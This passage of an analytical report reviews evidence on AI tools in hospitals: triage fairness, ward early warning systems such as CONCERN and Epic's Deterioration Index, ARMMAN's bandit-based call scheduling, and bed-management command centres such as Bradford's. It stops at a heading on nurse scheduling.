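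Ashour and colleagues also modelled the possible effects of such software on 10,000 visits. They projected that it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more of the others, or roughly three or four false alarms for each extra patient caught. This tradeoff could well be worthwhile, but each false alarm puts someone ahead of people who may need care more, and the model leaves out the extra time those people wait. TriageGO's results look better than this projection, since nurses using it caught more critical patients while ranking a smaller share of all patients as urgent. The review's findings on fairness are also projected from assumptions rather than measured.

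Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked only for prospective studies with real patients in primary care, where most triage tools are symptom checkers. They screened 1,428 records and found four studies, all of which tested tools that follow fixed rules rather than use machine learning. None of the studies compared accuracy between groups of patients, although some had collected age, sex or ethnicity.

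Emergency triage seems only slightly better in this respect. AI CERTs cites an article that found that seven of 57 triage studies reported results by group. Without those results, an overall accuracy figure can hide a group for whom the software works badly. For example, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026), a tool tuned to the majority might rank patients too low if they describe their symptoms differently because of language or culture.

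The effect on the whole waiting room should be easier to measure than fairness, because hospitals already record when each patient arrives, sees a doctor and leaves. Researchers could report waits for each triage level, including the longest waits, and count the patients who walked out or came back within a few days. They could do this at scale at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system. AHRQ describes plans to introduce a machine-learning triage tool in 21 of Kaiser's emergency departments and study how it affects timeliness and length of stay.

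## What happened when AI told staff which patients to attend to?

Early warning systems influence which ward patients get attention from nurses, doctors and the rapid response team. In the largest randomised trial covered here, fewer patients died on units that used such a system, but more went unexpectedly to intensive care. Studies of these systems provide much less information about patients who never triggered an alert.

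### The cost of an alert

Suppose a hospital has 200 ward patients and 2% of them, or four people, will deteriorate during a twelve-hour shift. Its early warning system has a sensitivity of 75%, so it flags three of the four. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags a tenth of the other 196. For *N* patients, of whom a share *p* will deteriorate,

$$\text{alerts} = N\,[\,p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})\,]$$

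In this example, the system raises about 23 alerts, three of them correct. If each takes 15 minutes to check, staff spend nearly six hours on them, or almost two hours per deteriorating patient found. Most alerts are false, even though the system correctly raises no alert for 90% of stable patients, because there are 49 stable patients for each one who deteriorates.

The six hours of answering alerts would take up about 1% of the shift if 40 nurses shared the work, but nearly half the shift for a single rapid response team. By the formula for one radiologist's queue, a flagged patient would wait about 13 minutes for that team on average. If the hospital lowered the threshold to catch the fourth deteriorating patient as well, and specificity fell to 80%, the team would get 43 alerts and be busy 90% of the time. It would then take an average of two and a quarter hours to arrive, and might see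 all four patients too late.

Staff can also start ignoring alerts. If they check only ten of the original 23 alerts, chosen at random, they will find 1.3 of the three true cases on average. According to DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, an earlier automated score at Duke's hospital wore nurses out with alarms without reducing deaths or intensive-care transfers.

### A score built from nurses' concern

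Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs show it. A patient may look paler, or her blood pressure may take longer to recover after she is turned in bed. The nurse then checks on her more often and adds comments to the record, but other staff rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*.

The CONCERN early warning system turns these habits into a score. It looks at how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Its developers trained it on about 217,000 hospital stays to predict from one day's records whether a patient would deteriorate the next day. It updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name every hour. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, so a false warning probably takes up less staff time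 than a phone alert would.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the system's icon and 37 to continue as usual, for a year at each site. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025.

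| | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |

If the adjusted figures are right, the system prevented about 100 deaths and caused about 100 extra transfers. The researchers argue that early transfer gives doctors a chance to treat patients in time, which would explain why deaths fell as transfers rose. The extra transfers amount to about one patient per hospital every two weeks, but when a unit is full, each one may displace another patient. Liu, a doctor who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system.

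The hospitals may have gained bed time overall while their intensive-care units became busier, because patients' stays were shorter. The researchers report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both imply 8.6%, or about 15 hours per patient.

The mortality result is impressive, but it does not cover every death. The analysis counted only the first bad event in each stay, so a patient who went to intensive care and then died there counted only as a transfer. This could make a system that increases transfers appear to prevent more deaths than it does. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death prevented for every 250 patients, but these percentages use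 the same first-event counts. They are also unadjusted, and the usual-care group had 12 intensive-care units, compared with nine in the CONCERN group.

Excluding patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event may have introduced a second bias. If a red icon led doctors to discuss these orders sooner, some dying patients would have dropped out of the CONCERN group's count but stayed in the other group's.

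The trial counted outcomes for all eligible patients on the units, whether or not the system flagged them. If staff had neglected patients with green icons badly enough to cause many deaths, the overall result would have been worse. But the main results don't report those patients separately, so a large benefit to the others could obscure a small harm to them. CONCERN and usual-care units also shared hospitals. If CONCERN units took intensive-care beds that usual-care patients needed, the system would look better than it was, though 100 transfers spread over 21 intensive-care units could hardly have had a large effect.

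Because the score depends on how nurses behave, it could also be wrong where nurses are short of time. A nurse with too many patients may check less often on one who worries her, and the system could then underestimate that patient's risk.

### Sending the alert to the rapid response team

Epic, which makes one of the most widely used hospital record systems in the United States, offers its own score, the Deterioration Index. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) studied it in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its New Jersey hospitals. *NEJM AI* published the results in July 2026.

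The index uses 31 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a score above 60 sends an alert straight to the team's phones. The software holds the alert back if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Without this rule, one very ill patient could set off dozens of alerts a day.

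After the hospitals introduced the system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The adjusted odds of death were 18% lower, equivalent to a fall from 23.1% to about 19.8%, so differences between the patients seem to account for part of the raw improvement. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. If the adjusted estimate is right, the hospitals prevented one death for about every four extra stays with a call.

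The study compared earlier patients with later ones, so other improvements in care could have contributed. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the record system, and the researchers credit the combination rather than the score alone. The group of high-risk patients may also have changed. If nurses began measuring vital signs more often, they would have caught more brief abnormalities, and more patients who were only moderately ill would have passed 60. The group's death rate would then fall even if nobody's care improved. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem but may not remove it.

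The published figures cover only high-risk patients. The extra calls would have taken about 325 staff hours per thousand high-risk patients if each needed as much staff time as at the Sydney hospital, where eight staff typically spent 20 minutes on a call. Some of those staff would have come from other patients' bedsides. Death rates for everyone on the wards, including those who never scored above 60, would show whether other patients fared worse.

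An earlier study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), used a stronger design. It compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care. But the gap would also widen if staff neglected the patients just below the threshold.

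These studies also show that a hospital can learn little from the number of transfers or escalations alone. Transfers to intensive care rose with CONCERN, and the researchers interpreted the increase as timely rescue. Transfers did not rise significantly in New Jersey, and Pennic took this as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers. In the threshold study, fewer escalations were the measure of success. Any of these interpretations could be correct, but to judge them a hospital would need to know how the patients fared, including those already in intensive care.

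### Earlier alerts and their protocols

Older systems had mixed results. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of 2,353 flagged patients died, compared with 1.2% of 17,678 others. The software was good at finding patients at risk, but telling nurses about them made no difference to deaths or transfers. Because the unflagged group was much larger, it still accounted for 206 of the 450 deaths, so a hospital that moved attention to flagged patients would take it from a group with nearly half the deaths.

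In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's separate sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It flagged 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. This study did count sepsis cases among unflagged patients, but it tested the model's accuracy, not whether its alerts helped or harmed anyone.

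CHARTWatch flags high-risk patients at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Amol Verma and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths outside palliative care on the hospital's general medicine ward fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after it introduced the system. On specialty wards without the system, they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The main result includes every patient on the general medicine ward, flagged or not. This makes it more useful than a result for high-risk patients alone for detecting whether giving flagged patients more attention harmed the others.

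Sepsis alerts often come with a protocol that tells staff what to do next. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told *Scientific American* about an elderly woman with low blood pressure who triggered a sepsis alert. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could build up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to follow the protocol anyway, and he refused. A doctor then ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

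One story can't show how often this happens, but in this one three clinicians had to deal with a single alert, which the 15-minute estimate doesn't account for. Staff can also ignore an icon more easily than an alert that comes with instructions and a supervisor who expects them to follow those instructions.

### Planning around the number of visits staff can make

A threshold can produce 23 alerts on a day when staff have time for only ten visits. An alternative is to start with the ten visits and work out how best to use them. The most thoroughly tested example comes from outside hospitals, in a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to pregnant women and new mothers.

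ARMMAN's automated voice messages cost little to send, but many women stop listening. Health workers can call some of them to answer questions and encourage them to continue, but there are only a few dozen callers for thousands of women. Researchers working with ARMMAN first built a model to predict who would drop out. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that such a model may flag far more women than staff can call, and that it doesn't plan calls from week to week.

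They turned to a method called a restless multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that a gambler chooses between. "Restless" means that the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them, as patients do when nobody visits. Each woman is one machine, and a call is one play. A woman counts as listening in a given week if she heard more than 30 seconds of at least one message. Her chance of listening next week depends on whether she is listening this week and whether she gets a call. The software chooses whom to call, with at most *K* calls a week, to maximise the total number of weeks that women spend listening.

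Finding the perfect plan is hopeless for thousands of women, because the software would have to consider every combination of their states. The Whittle index avoids this by giving each woman a separate score. Imagine that ARMMAN earns a bonus every time it decides not to call her. With no bonus, a call that helps at all is worth making. As the bonus rises, leaving her alone becomes more attractive, until the two choices are equally good. The bonus at that point is her index:

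$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here *s* is her current state, λ is the bonus, and *Q* is the total future value of a choice if the software chooses well afterwards. ARMMAN calls the *K* women with the highest indices.

To see what the index measures, suppose calls help only women who aren't listening, and each week counts for 90% as much as the week before. A woman who isn't listening starts again the next week with probability *u* without a call and *c* with one. A woman who is listening continues with probability *k*.

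Having her listen this week is worth one week now, plus a higher chance that she listens next week, and so on. These gains add up to 1 + 0.9(*k* − *u*) + 0.9²(*k* − *u*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9(*k* − *u*)). A call raises her chance of listening next week by *c* − *u*, so

$$W = \frac{0.9\,(c-u)}{1-0.9\,(k-u)}$$

This is the number of extra weeks of listening that one call gains, with later weeks counting for less. Here are three invented women, none of whom is listening now:

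| Woman | Listens next week without a call (*u*) | With a call (*c*) | Keeps listening once she starts (*k*) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 60% | 40% | 0.30 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.64 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 90% | 0.19 |

A rule that puts the highest risk first would call C, who is the least likely to listen on her own. A rule that looks only one week ahead would call A, whose chance of listening rises the most. The Whittle index picks B, because a call has a fair chance of success and she will probably keep listening afterwards.

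### What the calls achieved

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. In one group ARMMAN made no extra calls. In each of the other two it called about 225 women a week, chosen by the Whittle index in one group and in order of enrolment in the other. The researchers counted the weeks of listening lost as women disengaged. The group with no extra calls lost 1,944 weeks. Calls in order of enrolment prevented 101 of these losses, and calls chosen by the index prevented 622, or 32%.

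That is six times the benefit from the same number of calls, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The index differed significantly from no calls, though only just (p = 0.044), and its difference from the simple order was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.098). The result counts every woman in each group, whether or not she got a call, as a hospital study should.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the project's first five years and describes a second trial, with 9,000 women. One version of the software was trained to predict behaviour accurately and then computed the indices. It prevented 10% of the losses, compared with 32% in the first trial. Another version, trained directly to choose calls that would increase listening, prevented 31%. The researchers concluded that a slightly less accurate model can be more useful if its errors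 matter less to the decision. ARMMAN has used the system, which has reached more than 350,000 mothers, since April 2022.

Listening is still only a proxy for health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 34,453 women to see whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of called mothers were taking calcium after giving birth, against 24.4% in the comparison group. More also knew their baby's birth weight (83.6% against 76.6%). Iron use was higher too (28.3% against 23.4%), but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.098).

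This evidence is fairly weak. The survey had more than 20 questions, so on average about one would reach significance by chance, and most showed no clear difference. The third cohort showed no significant benefit, perhaps because its members already listened more. Among the women whom health workers called, the researchers surveyed only those who had picked up, while the comparison group could include women who would have ignored a call. Women who answer these calls may already be more interested in health advice.

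To adapt the method to a ward, a hospital would rank patients by how much a visit would help them, then visit as many as staff could manage. Learning what happens without a visit would be the hard part. ARMMAN could withhold extra calls from a control group because everyone still received the messages, but a hospital could not ethically leave high-risk patients unvisited to improve its estimates. It might learn something from times when the team was busy elsewhere, although those times also differ from quieter ones in other ways.

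### Who never gets a call

The index favours women whom a call is likely to persuade. Researchers had sorted participants into 40 groups, and in the first week of the trial, all the women chosen by the index came from four of them, while those chosen by the simple order came from 20. This selectiveness may well be why the calls worked, but it leaves some women with little chance of ever getting one.

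Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) found in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* that a large share of the calls went to women at lower risk. ARMMAN measures risk by giving one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. The software's objective gave the same credit for every listener, so it gave no priority to women with more points.

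An obvious fix, giving the software no credit for getting low-risk women to listen, moved calls to the high-risk group in a simulation with 2,127 women. But within that group the calls still went to the women who were easiest to persuade, which left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call.

Jain and colleagues then let a manager give a broad instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women. Their software altered past call records to match the instruction, then calculated how much weight to give each woman's listening to make those calls the likely choice. With this method, only seven high-risk women had no chance of a call. Some lower-risk women lost calls and listened less. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers say the method needs more testing before ARMMAN can use it.

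Another approach is to include fairness between groups in the objective from the start. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried objectives that favour the worst-off group or balance the gains of all groups. In three simulations, these objectives made results up to several times more equal without a drastic loss of total benefit.

A programme can check fairness only for the groups it records. ARMMAN does not collect caste or religion, according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), so the researchers test for gaps by income and education. Not collecting this data protects women's privacy but could leave a gap between castes undetected. The training data can also keep old gaps in place. In follow-up tests in 2022, described in *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023), each new model was trained on the records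 of the previous test. If one model seldom selects a group for calls, the next model's training data will contain little evidence of whether calls would help that group.

Patients who need a lot of help quickly may lose out in a similar way. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) simulated a queue of 50 jobs in which one group had short jobs with generous deadlines and another had long jobs with tight ones. The standard Whittle index gave the second group less service, though the gap shrank as the number of servers rose from 20 to 40. The example is extreme, because many of the long jobs may have been impossible to finish on time, but on a ward, too, spending an hour on one patient who needs it right now can look like a poor use of a nurse who could help four others.

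## What happened when AI helped to manage beds and discharges?

Hospitals use bed-management software to get patients into suitable beds sooner. Several hospitals report large improvements, but the most thorough evaluation, of a command centre in Bradford, England, found no clear benefit to patients. None of these results comes from an agent that assigns ward beds on its own.

The software does up to four jobs. It predicts which emergency patients will need a ward bed, predicts which ward patients will leave, matches patients to beds, and shows staff what is delaying the next move, such as a bed that needs cleaning.

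### Predicting who will need a bed

Most hospitals request a ward bed only after a doctor decides to admit the patient. Staff must then find a bed and a ward team and prepare the transfer, which takes time even when a bed is free. If software predicted the admission at triage, staff could do this work while the patient was still having tests.

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model and triage nurses predicted which emergency patients would be admitted at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They trained the model on well over a million past emergency visits. For two months in autumn 2024, 574 nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and the researchers compared their predictions with the model's on 46,912 visits.

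| | Nurses | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions that were correct | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Predicted admissions that happened | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The top row makes both look better than they are. These figures imply that the hospitals admitted about one patient in five, so always answering "no" would have been right about 80% of the time. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) found that nurses at a community hospital were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were later admitted.

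Adding the nurses' answers to the Mount Sinai model did not help. With a stricter threshold, the model was right 86.7% of the time alone and 86.2% with the nurses' votes. The model already used the nurses' triage notes and the urgency levels they had assigned, so this comparison does not measure the full value of their judgement. A yes-or-no vote also leaves out how sure a nurse is, and Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses beat a scoring tool when they felt confident.

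The predictions did not change anyone's wait because the hospitals did not act on them. If they had, about four in ten of the beds they prepared would have been for people who then went home. Nover and colleagues warn that a hospital could hold such beds while other patients board. The next phase, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, is to use the predictions live and measure boarding times.

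A hospital can waste fewer beds by predicting the total number of admissions instead of whether each patient will be admitted. Suppose 20 people are in the emergency department and each has a 30% chance of admission. A bed prepared for any one of them would probably go unused, but there is an 89% chance that at least four of the 20 will need one.

The number of beds a hospital should prepare depends on how bad boarding is compared with leaving a prepared bed empty. If an hour of boarding is three times as bad as an hour with an empty bed, the hospital should keep adding beds as long as each has more than a one-in-four chance of being needed, which here means preparing seven. If an empty bed is three times as bad as boarding, the hospital should prepare only five.

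Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, simulated hourly proactive bed requests using data from a large emergency department. Average boarding times fell by 30–70%, and prepared beds stood empty for only modest periods. The method works best where beds are interchangeable, as on general medicine wards. Those wards took between 16% and 70% of patients admitted from the emergency department in the study's partner hospitals.

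Early requests save preparation time but do not create beds. In a full hospital, they may reserve the next free bed for the emergency department ahead of another patient. The simulation's objective penalizes boarding, empty prepared beds and large batches of requests, but not the wait of a patient elsewhere who needed the same bed.

The hospital also needs to know how many beds will come free. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* that a hospital expecting too few discharges could transfer patients with simpler needs to neighbouring hospitals. That could shorten boarding, but some families would have to travel further to visit.

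### Matching patients to beds

A free bed may be unsuitable for the next patient in line because it is in a room for the other sex, or because the patient has an infection and needs a single room. *BedreFlyt* (2025), a project that simulates hospital wards, also considers whether a patient needs continuous monitoring, and points out that other patients still need care while a nurse looks for a suitable bed.

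Matching patients to beds is Ferzana's allocation problem with one more condition, that the bed suits the patient. Here *x* is 1 if patient *i* gets bed *j* and 0 otherwise, *h* is the harm that the patient avoids by getting a bed now, and *s* is 1 if the bed suits the patient and 0 if not. A bed without a nurse to staff it suits nobody. The software chooses

$$\max_{x} \sum_i \sum_j h_i\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1, \quad x_{ij} \le s_{ij}$$

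Each patient gets at most one bed, and each bed takes at most one patient. Suppose a hospital has two free beds tonight, one in a women's bay and one in a single room, and expects no more until morning, ten hours from now. The harm figures are invented.

| Patient | Suitable beds | Harm from waiting until morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, a woman with pneumonia, in the emergency department | Either | 6 |
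| B, a man with flu, in the emergency department | Single room | 3 |
| C, a man ready to leave intensive care | Single room | 8 |
| D, a woman due for an operation tomorrow | Either | 4 |

C's figure is high because a sicker patient needs his intensive-care bed. If the software minimizes only hours of waiting in the emergency department, it puts A in the women's bay and B in the single room, which saves 20 hours of waiting and prevents 9 units of harm. If it minimizes harm to everyone, A still gets the women's bay but C gets the single room, which prevents 14 units. The emergency department's figures then look worse, because B waits there all night for a bed.

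Someone has to choose the harm figures, and small changes to them can change who gets a bed. If delaying D's operation counted as 7 units of harm, she would get the women's bay and A would spend the night in the emergency department. The order of decisions matters too. A manager who gave A the single room, perhaps because it came free first, would leave a bed that neither man could use.

Researchers call a fuller version the patient-to-room assignment problem. According to *Combinatorial and Computational Insights about Patient-to-room Assignment under Consideration of Roommate Compatibility* (2025), the original definition assumed that the hospital knew every patient's departure date in advance, while later versions treat length of stay as uncertain. The paper also cites a system designed to imitate professional bed staff's decisions. Such a system would copy the staff's mistakes, as triage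 software trained on doctors' past decisions copies theirs.

*Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) aims to reduce deaths. It estimates how placement affects different patients' risk of dying and concludes that hospitals could prevent some deaths by assigning beds differently, without adding beds. Reducing deaths is a much better target than reducing emergency waits, but a hospital would have to try the assignment rule to find out whether the estimates hold.

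### The Bradford command centre

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital, opened its command centre in 2019. Staff work there around the clock, in front of a wall of screens that update about every three minutes. The screens show free and dirty beds, delays in the emergency department, unfinished discharge tasks, patients who are getting sicker and patients on the wrong ward. One display flags patients who still haven't moved into a clean bed 30 minutes after it was assigned to them. People still decide who goes where. In *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024) consider "augmented intelligence" a more accurate description of the software than "artificial intelligence".

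They compared Bradford with a hospital trust in nearby Huddersfield, using records from January 2018 to August 2021. Bradford had 203,807 emergency admissions in that time and the control trust had 291,018. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later results depart from it. These are the simple averages for each phase, as percentages of emergency admissions:

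| Phase at Bradford | Deaths, Bradford | Deaths, control | Readmitted within 72 hours, Bradford | Readmitted within 72 hours, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before (January–June 2018) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Wider patient-flow programme (from July 2018) | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| Screens introduced (from May 2019) | 1.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Centre active (from December 2019) | 1.7% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
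| Training resumed (May–August 2021) | 1.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

Death rates rose and fell together at both sites. After adjusting for trends and the pandemic, Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* that Bradford's rate fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the phase, and the control trust's by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Bradford's rate cannot actually have fallen by 2.5 points, because only 1.5% of patients died at the start. The estimate is probably that large because it is hard to project a trend from six months of data.

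Bradford's results look better on readmissions, but almost all of the improvement came with the patient-flow programme, ten months before the first screens. The control trust's readmissions roughly doubled in 2019, which could reflect a change in how it recorded them as much as in care. When the researchers tested the technology separately from the wider programme, they found no significant effect on deaths, readmissions, length of stay or emergency waits.

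This does not prove that the command centre failed. It had been active for only a few months when Covid-19 changed how every hospital worked. Managers from the control trust also visited Bradford and set up a similar centre, so the comparison would understate any benefit. For the phase when Bradford's centre became active, the results are compatible with anything from its death rate improving by 1.2 points more than the control trust's to improving by 1.3 points less, and both are large differences when so few patients die. The waiting-time data are also weak, because more than half of emergency visits in that phase had no recorded time of treatment.

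Varghese lists better results from Bradford, including a 90% cut in bed misallocations and a rise in early discharges from 35% to 54%, but warns against reading such figures as proof of cause. Even if the figures are accurate, the changes could have made little difference to the average stay. If "early" means early in the day, and the extra 19% of patients each left four hours sooner, the average stay would shorten by about 45 minutes out of 77 hours, which is too little for the study to have detected.

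### Tension between the centre and the wards

The researchers also observed the centre for more than 70 hours and carried out 19 interviews. Staff liked having one place to take problems that crossed departments, and managers who had worked in separate offices found it useful to share a room. During the pandemic, staff at the centre sometimes saw a patient's Covid-19 result before the patient's doctors did.

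Ward staff felt watched. The centre pressed them to keep discharge dates current, and one manager thought they saw this as "a big stick". Staff in the emergency department were upset when people from the centre came to ask about patients who had been there for two and a half hours without a plan.

Some ward staff may have delayed recording empty beds because they knew the centre would send another patient, which meant more work. Such delays make the software undercount free beds, so patients elsewhere wait for beds that are already empty. At one meeting, a senior clinician counted 62 patients with no expected discharge date and 24 whose date had passed. Staff in the centre often telephoned wards for figures that were supposed to be on the screens.

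The two meanings of "acuity" also caused disagreements. When a ward refused a patient because its acuity was too high, the centre checked how many of the ward's patients had high early warning scores. If only one did, the centre asked whether the ward meant that its patients needed a lot of personal care, and considered sending a healthcare assistant instead of a registered nurse. This can get the right help to a ward, but the display measures only how ill patients are, so a ward whose patients need a lot of nursing has to argue for help.

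People in the centre sometimes noticed risks that the screens did not show. A patient-flow coordinator suggested moving a staff member to the emergency department from a ward, where they were watching over a patient at risk of falling. A matron wanted to be sure that the patient was settled first, so two colleagues walked to the ward to check. Software designed only to minimise emergency waits would not have taken the ward patient's safety into account.

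### Later results and vendors' figures

The University of Michigan's command centre relies on an AI tool, built in-house, that helps staff place patients. Gavin reports in *America doesn't have enough hospital beds. This could help* that in its first two years the time adults spent waiting for beds fell by 33%. Stays became 8% shorter, after adjusting for the complexity of patients' needs, and the hospital accepted 80% of requests to transfer patients from elsewhere, up from 70%. The university estimates that this was like opening 63 more beds.

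These results are better supported than a vendor's promises, because the team published its evaluation in *NEJM Catalyst*. But the people who built and ran the centre wrote the evaluation, it mentions no control hospital, and the university changed other procedures at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison at Bradford would also have shown fewer deaths and readmissions after its patient-flow programme, but the control trust and the dates weakened the case that the programme was responsible.

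The American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (2026) reports hospital groups' own results. At three hospitals run by Sutter Health, emergency visits became 8% shorter in 2025, while transfers and direct admissions rose by 29%. Some of the freed capacity evidently went to patients who did not come through the emergency department. Reviews of command centres are cautious. *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems* found the early results encouraging but the literature sparse, and *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres* found little published about the centres' effects.

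Savings claims need particular care because shorter stays save a hospital money only if it spends less when a patient leaves. If another patient takes the bed, the hospital treats more people and may earn more, but it still has to pay the nurses. GE HealthCare's *The Queen's Health Systems saves $20 million in the first year* compares the average length of stay in 2024 with that in 2023 and values each day saved at $1,200, so the $20 million represents about 16,700 patient-days.

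Newer products forecast further ahead or are marketed as coordinating discharges. In September 2026, GE HealthCare launched software that forecasts shortages of beds and staff up to 72 hours ahead and recalculates each patient's likely discharge day every hour, according to Fred Pennic's *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (2026). The software also recommends what staff should do first. Its first two customers had not yet started using it.

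Kontakt.io claims that its Patient Flow Agent, which helps manage beds and discharges, can shorten stays by 0.1 days or more and raise discharges before noon by up to 25%, according to 24x7 Magazine. If patients stay five days on average, a reduction of 0.1 days would free about four beds in a 200-bed hospital. That reduction would be useful and is quite believable, but so far the figure comes only from the company.

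In November 2026 Ambience Healthcare launched a set of tools, including one called Discharge Readiness. Jasmine Pennic's *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite* (2026) gives as its main result a 6.5% rise in one customer's case mix index. This index measures how complex a hospital's patients are according to its records, and it affects what insurers pay. Better records could raise the index even if no patients went home sooner.

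*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) proposes using several AI agents to coordinate patients' movements. To test an agent that assigns beds, a hospital could let it make the decisions in randomly chosen weeks and leave them to bed managers in the others, then compare what happened to every patient who needed a bed.

### Who does the extra work

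Some discharges can be sped up without burdening anyone. A patient who is dressed and waiting for a prescription benefits from leaving sooner, and so does the person who needs the bed. Michigan cut the time between an adult's discharge order and departure by 12%, and that time is probably mostly this kind of waiting. But shortening a stay while the patient still needs care can harm the patient, as the readmissions after early discharge from intensive care showed.

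Shorter stays give wards more work even when they do not harm patients. A full 24-bed ward with an average stay of four days has six admissions and six discharges a day. If the average stay falls to three days, it has eight of each. Nurses handle a third more arrivals and departures, and cleaners prepare a third more beds. The remaining patients also need more care on average, because the days cut from the end of a stay are usually the easiest. A nurse-to-patient ratio would not reflect this extra work, since the ward still has 24 patients.

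If cleaners are already busy, discharging patients sooner may just leave their beds dirty for longer. Screens at Bradford's centre showed which beds were dirty, and staff telephoned wards to speed up cleaning. This helps when someone has forgotten to clean a bed, but not when the cleaners have no time.

Patients who are neither very sick nor about to leave may also wait longer. A senior clinician at Bradford suggested that doctors use the displays to visit the sickest patients first, then those due to go home, and then "all this lot in the middle". This order is sensible, but a patient in the middle group with an unnoticed problem waits longer for a doctor to spot it. The Chicago plan to give case managers to patients with the shortest expected stays raised a similar problem.

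A hospital may also use faster turnover to fill more of its beds. According to Varghese, Johns Hopkins assigned beds to emergency patients 38% faster after opening its command centre, while occupancy rose from 85% to 92%. More people got care, but fewer beds were left for a sudden rush. If one comes at night, the hospital may have to cancel the next day's operations to make room.

The outcomes reported from Bradford do not include cancelled operations, cleaners' workloads or the time relatives spent caring for people who came home sooner. Cancellations would be the easiest to add, because hospitals already keep operating schedules. Someone would have to ask relatives how much time they spent on care, a week or two after the discharge.

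## What happens when AI plans nurses' shifts and assignments?

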